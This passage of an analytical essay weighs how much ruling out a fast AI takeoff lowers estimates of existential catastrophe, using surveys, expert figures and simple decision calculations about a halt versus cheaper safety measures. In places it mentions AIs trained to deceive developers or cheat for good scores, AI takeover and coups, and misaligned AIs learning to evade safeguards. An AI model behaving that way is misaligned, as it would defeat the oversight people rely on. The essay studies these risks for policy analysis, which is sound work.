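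Shah considered gradual takeoff much more likely, and his two figures are consistent only if he did. A one-in-seven chance of the week-long takeoff would account for his entire 10 per cent (0.7 ÷ 7) and leave no risk from anything slower. If he gave it a 5 per cent chance, it contributed 3.5 points, and the risk without it was about 7 per cent. If he gave it a 10 per cent chance, it contributed 7 points, and the risk without it was about 3 per cent. Ruling it out would remove about a third of the risk in the first case and two-thirds in the second. The calculation is rough, partly because "doom" may cover more than extinction.

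Other well-known estimates don't separate the two cases.

| Person and year | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019 | Extinction by AI that works against humans | No extra effort to prevent it | about 10% |
| Shah, 2019 | Doom | AI goes from below human level to 10,000 times human ability in a week | about 70% |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | Realistic efforts to prevent it | 22% |
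| Christiano, 2023 | Takeover by AIs that humans built | No effort to prevent it | about 50% |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Existential catastrophe from AI | None stated | 1–10% |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | AI takeover within ten years | None stated | about 35% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | None stated | more than 10% |

Paul Christiano's 22 per cent is the most informative of these because he was the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff when he gave it, so he can't have attributed most of it to an overnight leap. It consists of a 15 per cent chance that AIs built by humans take over and a 7 per cent chance that those AIs build smarter ones that do. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in some way, including through AI takeover, within ten years of building powerful AI.

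Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. He thought his 15 per cent estimate would rise to about 50 if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. Efforts to prevent one could therefore matter about as much as takeoff speed. His numbers are probably out of date, given his warning in November 2026 that AI could take over within a year.

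William MacAskill added that his range of 1 to 10 per cent depends on what "existential risk" covers. He expected a fairly mild intelligence explosion, and thought this might explain much of why he was more optimistic than colleagues such as Carl Shulman. This is good evidence that speed matters to people who have thought about it for years, but it doesn't show how much.

The last two rows of the table look further apart than they are. Buck Shlegeris largely accepts an estimate by another safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that about a quarter of AI takeovers would end in human extinction. A 35 per cent chance of takeover then means about a 9 per cent chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, puts extinction within the decade above 10 per cent, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

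Some people give high estimates whether takeoff is fast or gradual. A participant in a 2023 online discussion put the chance of doom at 75 per cent if artificial general intelligence arrives before 2035, and found both a fast takeover and a gradual takeoff with many AIs plausible. The participant wasn't nearly certain of doom, partly because AIs in a gradual takeoff might be superintelligent by 2023 standards but not by those of the civilization they would have to defeat. The participant also warned that progress could be smooth around human level and still jump later.

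### Shah's reasons now

Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, was still fairly optimistic in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025. He found catastrophic misalignment plausible but had seen no argument that made him expect it by default. In 2019 his main reason for optimism had been gradual progress. He still expected to see many problems in advance, but this time he put more weight on the weakness of the arguments for expecting misalignment.

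For example, he agreed that developers might accidentally train an AI to deceive them. But they train AIs on tasks that last perhaps a week or a month, so he expected such an AI to learn to cheat for a good score within that time. Taking over the world requires a much longer-term goal. He couldn't rule out that short-term cheating would grow into long-term plotting. He also wasn't much reassured by how well current models behave, because he had originally worried about AIs whose reasoning people can no longer follow.

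Rob Wiblin, the host, writes in a summary of the interview that Shah expects an intelligence explosion to take years rather than months. Shah also thinks that AIs able to speed up AI research will speed up alignment research about as much, because the two kinds of work are similar. He is less confident that they will do the same for governance, which needs different skills and depends on people who may not want to use AI for it. If he is right, a faster takeoff would be more dangerous mainly because governments would have too little time to respond. The 70 per cent figure from 2019 may then be a poor guide to what he would say about a takeoff lasting a year.

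### A tree with a catastrophe at its root

One entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk appears to supply the missing comparison between fast and slow takeoff. It sorts AI catastrophes by how intense competition is, how fast takeoff is, whether one AI or several dominate, and whether the AI is misaligned, and it gives a probability for every branch.

In the branch with intense competition and fast takeoff, for instance, a single AI dominates in 60 per cent of cases and is misaligned in 70 per cent of those. Several AIs share power in the other 40 per cent, and they are misaligned 80 per cent of the time. Together that makes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 74 per cent. The other branches work the same way:

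| Competition | Takeoff | Share of all catastrophes | Of these, share with misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense | Fast | 30% | 74% |
| Mild | Fast | 12% | 66% |
| Intense | Slow | 30% | 64% |
| Mild | Slow | 28% | 53% |

If we combine the rows, AI is misaligned in 72 per cent of the fast-takeoff catastrophes and 58 per cent of the slow ones. Because both percentages are calculated only among catastrophes, they don't show how likely catastrophe is at either speed, or how much a slower takeoff would reduce that likelihood.

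Every branch of the tree assumes that a catastrophe has already happened, so its percentages don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Similarly, if drivers were drunk in 72 per cent of fatal accidents on motorways and 58 per cent of those on country roads, those figures wouldn't show how likely anyone is to die on either kind of road. Misaligned AI also doesn't have to be the main cause of the catastrophes in the tree, since the entry attributes only 35 per cent of them to a loss of control over AI.

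The tree does contain a more useful number. Fast takeoff precedes 42 per cent of the catastrophes (30 + 12). To turn this into the danger of a fast takeoff, we also need to know how common fast takeoffs are when we don't assume a catastrophe:

P(catastrophe given fast) = P(fast given catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) ÷ P(fast)

The entry puts the overall chance of a catastrophe at 26 per cent if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Three invented values for the chance of a fast takeoff then give these results:

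| Chance of a fast takeoff | Catastrophe if takeoff is fast | Catastrophe if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 19% |
| 42% | 26% | 26% |
| 60% | 18% | 38% |

So the same tree is consistent with a fast takeoff being three times as dangerous as a slow one, equally dangerous, or half as dangerous. Even the 42 per cent is doubtful, because some of the reasons given for the branches concern how likely each world is in general, not how likely it is given a catastrophe, and the two are easy to confuse.

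The 26 per cent also includes disasters that are not existential. According to the entry, humanity would recover from more than half of the disasters it covers. That leaves an 11.7 per cent chance of a permanent catastrophe. Loss of control accounts for 5.7 percentage points of this, and other causes, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter that AI helped cause, account for the other 6.

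### How researchers divide the risk

Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked a question of the same form in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers at leading organizations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The researchers had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of several scenarios was to be the one that happened. On average they answered as follows (rounding takes the total to 101):

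| Scenario | Average share |
|---|---|
| A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Many influence-seeking AIs fail catastrophically | 16% |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | 18% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Something else | 25% |

Only the first scenario, which the survey named after Bostrom's book, requires a fast takeoff. These researchers therefore placed most of the risk in scenarios that can happen without one. Of those who replied, 69 per cent had lowered their probability for the first scenario since entering the field. They may have done so because they came to think another disaster would happen first, rather than because they stopped believing in fast takeoff.

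Ruling out fast takeoff could remove more than 16 per cent of the risk, because some of the other scenarios, such as a war or a failure of many AIs, might also follow a fast takeoff. The researchers also disagreed widely and had little confidence in their estimates. The middle half of their answers for the first scenario ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair dice).

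### Surveys about extinction

Other surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is, usually without mentioning speed. The best known is one of AI researchers that Katja Grace has led four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 participants who had published in leading AI venues. Grace's team gave many of them one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

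| What would cause it | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% |

Extinction from losing control of advanced AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet its median estimate is twice as high, as it was in 2022. Different people answered each question, but changing the wording seems able to shift the answers about as much as many of the differences that people try to explain by beliefs about takeoff speed.

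Grace's team also asked about an intelligence explosion. They presented the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Among 299 answers, the median was a 41 to 60 per cent chance that this argument was broadly correct. The median probability that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level was only 10 per cent.

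We can't work out from these medians how much speed adds to the risk, because different estimates fit the survey equally well. A respondent might give a 10 per cent chance to the two-year takeoff and a 5 per cent chance to extinction. If they think such a takeoff has a 40 per cent chance of causing extinction, the risk without it is about 1 per cent. If they put that chance at 10 per cent, the risk without it is about 4 per cent.

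Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it didn't specify how extinction would happen, what the AI would be capable of or when. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. A vague question may be enough for that purpose, but one respondent could have imagined an overnight takeover and another a century of decline, and both answers would have gone into the same median.

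### Slow and rapid progress to 2030

A newer survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, does cover different rates of AI progress. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a panel of AI experts and other forecasters estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The report gives the median expert's estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

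| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid AI progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe this century by five. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

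The scenarios, however, describe how capable AI will be in 2030, not how long it will take to go from human level to far beyond it. AI could still be only an assistant in 2030 and then far surpass people within a month in 2045. The slow scenario also makes it more likely that AI never surpasses people this century, which would lower the risk for reasons unrelated to takeoff speed. But a critic of the panel's scenarios complained in November 2025 that even the slow one described something close to artificial general intelligence. If forecasters read it that way, the scenarios differed less than their labels suggest.

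Takeoff may be slower if AI reaches human level sooner. MacAskill leans slightly towards thinking that faster AI progress now would be good, partly because an intelligence explosion that began sooner would have fewer chips to run on and would be more drawn out. Rapid progress before 2030 could therefore lead to a slower takeoff than reaching human-level AI in 2045.

The panel's question also leaves out some existential catastrophes, such as one in which billions of people could live on but had permanently lost control of their future. It does include a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity, even though the survivors would almost certainly recover.

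### Why comparing people doesn't isolate speed

It is tempting to compare people who expect a fast takeoff with people who expect a gradual one, and to treat the gap between their estimates as the effect of speed. But they usually disagree about other things as well. Take two imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance of a fast takeoff | Catastrophe if fast | Catastrophe if not fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
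| Anna | 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Ben | 10% | 30% | 10% | 12% |

Anna's and Ben's probabilities of catastrophe are 74 points apart. If Ben adopted Anna's estimate of how likely a fast takeoff is and changed nothing else, his probability would rise by only 14 points, to 26 per cent. The other 60 points come from Anna's belief that AI is very dangerous at any speed. She may think that alignment is extremely hard, or that governments will never act.

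Disagreements between forecasters can be much larger than the fivefold effect of rapid progress in the 2026 survey. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent, a 167-fold difference. All the concerned participants were experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on general questions. The groups therefore differed in background and methods as well as in their beliefs about AI.

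People also differ in how familiar they are with the arguments. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarizes a survey by Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which found that AI experts disagree partly because some have encountered the main ideas of AI safety more than others. Field found one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. Someone who has read a lot about AI safety may take both fast takeoff and misalignment more seriously, without either belief causing the other. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to read about it.

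Estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent. The organizers had invited leaders in the field, who are unlikely to have chosen that work if they thought the risk negligible. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports medians of 20 and 30 per cent on two questions, from respondents who included staff of OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and other organizations concerned with AI risk. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5 per cent on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

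At the summit, people who expected artificial general intelligence sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates could account for only about 6 per cent (0.25²) of the variation in their risk estimates. This only hints that beliefs about takeoff speed may also explain little, since expected dates and expected takeoff speeds are different things.

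Comparing one person's estimates for both speeds, such as Shah's from 2019, avoids some of these problems but not all. Shah remarked that a world in which fast takeoff was true would be weird in many ways. AI would presumably be easy to improve there, so a small group might be able to build a dangerous system, which would raise the risk at any takeoff speed. If governments forced takeoff to go slowly in that world, that would not necessarily lower the risk to what Shah expects in a world where AI is hard to improve.

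### How large a reduction?

The published figures allow only a rough range. MacAskill's 10 to 20 per cent for a very large intelligence explosion is a reasonable starting point for the chance of a fast takeoff, though evidence from 2026 may justify a higher figure. The 2026 survey suggests that a fast takeoff might increase the risk fivefold, and Shah's figures imply a roughly tenfold increase if he gave the week-long takeoff a 5 per cent chance. The next table shows how far the total risk falls if we learn that takeoff won't be fast.

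| Danger of a fast takeoff compared with a slower one | 10% chance of fast | 20% chance of fast | 50% chance of fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as great | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| Five times | 29% | 44% | 67% |
| Ten times | 47% | 64% | 82% |

If a fast takeoff has a 10 or 20 per cent chance of happening, ruling it out removes between a tenth and two-thirds of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who put that risk at 20 per cent would lower it to between 7 and 18 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares should change their estimate even less, because they expect nearly any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, however long it takes to arrive.

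The reduction is larger for people who began with more confidence in a fast takeoff. If someone was certain of a fast takeoff, as in the classical story, ruling it out would cut their estimate of the risk by half if a fast takeoff is twice as dangerous as a slower one, and by 90 per cent if it is ten times as dangerous. The reduction also depends on what counts as fast. If a one-year takeoff counts, the chance of a fast takeoff may be 50 per cent or higher. But people have more time to react in a year than in a week, so the increase in danger should be well below the tenfold increase that Shah's figures imply for a week.

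## Do the weaker arguments still support extreme conclusions?

Ruling out a fast takeoff might lower someone's estimate of the risk from 20 per cent to 7 per cent. A 7 per cent risk doesn't justify telling people they will almost certainly die, but many people would pay a lot to reduce it. Writers on AI risk draw at least five different conclusions, and these need different support.

| Conclusion | How large the risk has to be | What else has to be true |
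|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone | Close to 100% | Alignment, defence and early correction all fail |
| There is a substantial chance of existential catastrophe | At least several per cent | The loss is permanent |
| Safety work deserves high priority | Possibly below 1% | Useful work is available now |
| The world should be ready to halt AI development | Large enough that a halt may become necessary | The tools take time to build and aren't too dangerous themselves |
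| The world should halt now | High even after cheaper measures | A halt would work, and waiting would be worse |

### Near-certain extinction

Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls such confidence premature because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or how the world will change before anyone builds one.

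If extinction requires all three steps to go badly, a 99.5 per cent chance of extinction requires an average chance of about 99.8 per cent for each step. If each has a 90 per cent chance of going badly, the total is 73 per cent, and if each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 12.5 per cent. Modest doubts about each step therefore rule out near-certainty but leave a large risk. The chances for the second and third steps must be estimated assuming the earlier ones have already gone badly. This may make them higher than they first appear, since a world that fails at alignment may be careless about defence too.

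Recent events offer some evidence on the third question. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its developer does no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulation. Kraus found this combination implausible. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician proved the hypothesis with the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). By then California required developers to publish safety frameworks, and companies were disclosing their agents' failures. These precautions may well be inadequate, but people had responded more than they do in the story.

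### What MacAskill and Bensinger disagreed about

MacAskill criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on social media in 2025. He thought the global halt it demands was extremely unlikely and could do harm. For example, if only the leading developers stopped, others would catch up. If development then resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more companies would be racing.

In his reply, Rob Bensinger of MIRI took MacAskill to be more or less telling governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. He wrote that if a plane had a one in ten chance of crashing, you would stop your family from boarding it, and that even if it were the only plane out of a war zone, you would be desperate to find another way out.

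MacAskill answered that this was not his view. He considered the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, perhaps 1 to 40 per cent, and favoured trying many technical and political measures, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He thought each would help a little and a lot of them would be easy. He also thought having the option of slowing AI down would be extremely valuable.

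MacAskill worried that presenting a halt as the only remedy would put people off these measures. He had recently tried to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The conversation failed because the potential donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and considered that a dumb idea. MacAskill also feared that people might concentrate AI development in very few hands to make it safer, which would make it easier for a human group to seize power.

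Their main disagreement was about whether partial measures would work. Bensinger replied that people and AIs below superhuman level would make "basically none" of the necessary progress on alignment during a race. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident enough of this to conclude that only a global moratorium would reduce the expected risk. One reader asked in turn why anyone should be confident that the other measures would be enough. But neither side needs that confidence to justify trying something, because a measure that takes few resources may be worthwhile even if it will probably fail, and so may a halt.

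Shlegeris, who discussed the reply with Bensinger, distinguished the book's headline claim from the weaker claims that matter most for decisions. He and MacAskill don't think the book justifies its headline claim, that superintelligence built on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. The weaker claims include that companies are behaving irresponsibly, that governments should get involved and monitor computing power, and that the world might at some point want to stop. Bensinger said agreement on these was overwhelmingly more important to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 per cent or much worse. Shlegeris replied that the book was written to emphasize the stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to that one.

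Bensinger is right that people with very different estimates of the risk can support the same preparations. But their estimates matter when they decide whether to use those preparations. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent and someone who puts it at 95 per cent may both want governments to be able to stop AI development, and still disagree about whether to stop it today.

Collier argued that the details of takeoff matter for policy too. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while the largest training runs in 2025 used tens of thousands. Collier traced this proposal to their beliefs that the danger will come from a single AI, that no other system could monitor or counter it, and that it could improve its own code so much that its supply of chips would hardly matter. If dangerous progress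 needs huge data centres instead, a much higher limit might be enough. A gradual takeoff that depends on chips would therefore make a halt easier to enforce, though it would weaken the case for an immediate one.

### A halt against a cheaper measure

Suppose there is a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. A four-year global halt would cut it to 5 per cent. A less drastic measure, such as compulsory safety testing, would cut it to 7 per cent and delay AI by about three months.

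To compare them, let the death of everyone alive count as a loss of 100. Delay could also lead to deaths, because advanced AI might cure diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of humanity. If we assume very optimistically that AI would have prevented all these deaths, a four-year delay would be a loss of 3 and a three-month delay a loss of about 0.2.

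net benefit = reduction in risk × loss from catastrophe − cost

The halt is then worth 0.05 × 100 − 3 = 2, and the cheaper measure 0.03 × 100 − 0.2 = 2.8. In the next table, other assumptions change, but the halt still halves the risk if it works, and the cheaper measure still cuts it by 30 per cent.

| Change to the example | Value of the halt | Value of the cheaper measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.8 |
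| The halt needs only 16 months | 4 | 2.8 |
| The initial risk is 20% | 7 | 5.8 |
| The initial risk is 5% | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Catastrophe is ten times as bad | 47 | 29.8 |
| Ten times as bad, and the halt has a 50% chance of working | 22 | 29.8 |
| Ten times as bad, halt 50% and measure 40% likely to work | 22 | 11.8 |

The halt is the better choice if the initial risk is above 14 per cent. Removing fast takeoff from the argument could therefore make the cheaper measure the better choice, for example by lowering someone's estimate of the risk from 20 per cent to 10. The cheaper measure would still be worth adopting at any risk above about 0.7 per cent.

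People who care about future generations will consider extinction much worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. The losses from delay then hardly matter, and the halt is the better choice at 10 per cent risk if both policies are sure to work. But if the policies might fail, the halt is better only if its chance of working is more than 60 per cent of the cheaper measure's chance, however high the stakes. A failed halt could also increase the risk. If it raised the risk from 10 to 12 per cent, perhaps by moving development into secret military projects, the halt's value in the sixth row would fall from 22 to 12.

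The world could also adopt both measures. If their effects multiply, the risk falls to 3.5 per cent (10 × 0.7 × 0.5), and the two together are worth 3.3 in the original example, more than either alone. But if the halt has only an 80 per cent chance of working, the two together are worth only 2.6, less than the cheaper measure alone.

Bostrom draws a more permissive conclusion than most safety researchers. He considers only people already alive and assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence raised this to 1,400 years, launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying was below 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. He leaves out future generations, for whom a delay of a few years would matter little compared with never existing. Even so, in many of his models it is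 best to pause for months or a few years once the technology is ready, while safety research makes rapid progress.

### What extra time would buy

Nobody knows how much a halt would reduce the risk, because this depends on how quickly safety research progresses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1 per cent a month. Gan adds a second condition, that no stage of development may be more than a year late, since a rival might otherwise take the lead.

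In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as a cap close to this one allows. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, making up the difference would take at least 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows for the whole takeoff. If safety research were half as productive, it would take 34 months, and no policy could meet both the cap and the deadline.

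Gan considers a policy that begins with a period of safety research alone and then follows the normal path of development with more safety work. At the lowest productivity at which this policy meets both conditions, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, against 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. These figures depend on guesses about how dangerous AI is, but they show why even someone who expects a very high risk might prefer a temporary slowdown to an indefinite ban.

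A pause that only stops new training would achieve less. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of continuing to run the existing one. Stopping development removes the first danger for as long as the pause lasts, but the existing model still poses a risk every month it runs.

### How much effort should people make early?

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, 2017), Robin Hanson argues that only an intelligence explosion would justify much early work on AI risk. He points out that companies and governments are much more powerful than most individuals, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them under control. He expects the same methods to work on AI unless one small project suddenly outgrows the rest of the world. The only other reason he sees for society to worry now is a wish to control all future generations,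 which he doesn't share.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson added that people will know more about the problem later and can then spend the money they have saved in the meantime. He compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to prevent nuclear war. But he accepted that people would have to prepare immediately if AI might arrive all at once, with a one in 200 chance each year, because it could then come next year.

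At the time, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but the evidence in 2026 no longer supports this assumption. He also said that people should build up a research field shortly before they need it. If AI may replace the best human researchers in 2027, this rule supports a large research effort now, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

Hanson's confidence in existing institutions is harder to dismiss, since they do restrain organizations that no single person could control. But these institutions rely on people who can refuse to cooperate, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make those people unnecessary. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* objected that Christiano and others worry about AI coups even though they expect smooth progress, and said Hanson should identify which of their premises is wrong. Waiting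 can also fail in a gradual takeoff if the necessary research takes longer than the takeoff.

Gradual takeoff changes which early work is worth doing. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* recommends looking for the parts of alignment that industry will not handle by default. A researcher adds little by fixing a fault that companies will soon have to fix anyway.

In Wiblin's interview, Shah said he works on AI safety because he thinks a plausible danger is enough to justify a significant effort. He expects neither a fast takeoff nor catastrophic misalignment by default, so his case for safety work doesn't rely on either.

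But a government can't decide how much to spend on a risk from its plausibility alone, because many other disasters are plausible too. The government also has to ask whether extra work would help. Shah believes it would, and he would particularly like someone to find ways to speed up AI governance. He is wary of binding promises about methods, because expert opinion changes. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to train AIs on more writing about alignment so the AIs could help with it. Many would now remove such writing from the training data, because it might teach a misaligned AI how to avoid safeguards.

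### Should governments act on these probabilities?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the kind of calculation made above. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or personal judgement. Insurers have records of past car accidents, and physicists have a good theory of asteroid impacts. For extinction by AI, they say, forecasters have only their judgement.

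A forecaster with a good record on other questions could still greatly exaggerate very small risks without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports a figure below 1 per cent. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better.

They also argue that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Even a 1 per cent chance of billions of deaths would seem to justify drastic measures, so they want much better evidence for that estimate. They think restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. They want governments to reject such restrictions and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

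Aryeh Englander, a reader, argued in the discussion on AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Englander agreed that policies should help if the risk is low, but thought they should also help if it is high.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends numerical forecasts. Words such as "negligible" are forecasts too, but different readers take them to mean very different things. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Some news articles were still saying then that it wouldn't happen. This shows that forecasts of unusual events can be useful, but the invasion had much closer historical precedents than an AI takeover does.

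The comparison of a halt with a cheaper measure uses 10 per cent as the risk if people adopt neither policy. Published estimates rarely say which precautions they assume, and companies make AI more controllable anyway because customers want it. If an estimate already allows for good safety testing, subtracting the benefit of testing counts that benefit twice.

Unreliable probabilities therefore weaken the case for some policies much more than for others. The halt becomes better than the cheaper measure when the risk exceeds 14 per cent. MacAskill's range of 1 to 40 per cent extends to both sides of that threshold, so it doesn't show which policy is better. But the cheaper measure is better than doing nothing throughout the range. A forecaster who put the risk at 0.4 per cent would reject even that measure if they counted only people alive today, but would accept it if they considered catastrophe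 ten times as bad.

### Halting now or preparing to halt

Readiness to halt is easier to defend than a halt because less is lost if the danger turns out to be small. If people stop only when tests go badly, and the chance of that is 30 per cent, the expected loss from a four-year halt falls from 3 units to 0.9. This approach works only if the tests reveal the danger in time and governments respond. If governments would respond too late in half of the bad cases, waiting gives up half the protection of an immediate halt.

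The "Pacing the Frontier" statement asks for this kind of preparation rather than an immediate halt. A later pause would let researchers study more powerful models, and clearer evidence of danger might make governments willing to pause for longer. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. But during the wait, AI companies may become so important to the economy that governments can no longer stop them. Preparing to pause is also risky, because a system strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could help a government suppress its opponents.

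### Which conclusions survive?

The next table removes one classical assumption at a time and leaves the others open.

| Assumption removed | Near-certain extinction | Substantial chance of existential catastrophe | Immediate global halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Only if lessons from weaker AIs almost certainly fail | Yes, but less likely | Only if cheaper measures or a later halt would fail |
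| A single dominant AI | Only if nearly all AIs share a fatal flaw or join together | Yes, through shared flaws or a gradual loss of control | Only if loyal AIs couldn't protect people |
| Expected-utility maximization | Only if training almost always produces AIs that want power badly enough | Yes, if some AIs that plan seek power | Only if developers couldn't prevent or contain such AIs |
| Superhuman capability | No | Only if the loss of control lasts or superintelligence follows | Hard to justify while people can limit what AIs control |

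The case for making safety work a high priority still holds if any of these assumptions is dropped, provided that some of the work is useful. The case for being ready to halt AI development also holds, although the purpose of that readiness changes. If takeoff were fast, governments would need to be able to stop development before takeoff began. If it were gradual, they could act on evidence from weaker systems, but they would have to stop companies on which much of the economy already depended.
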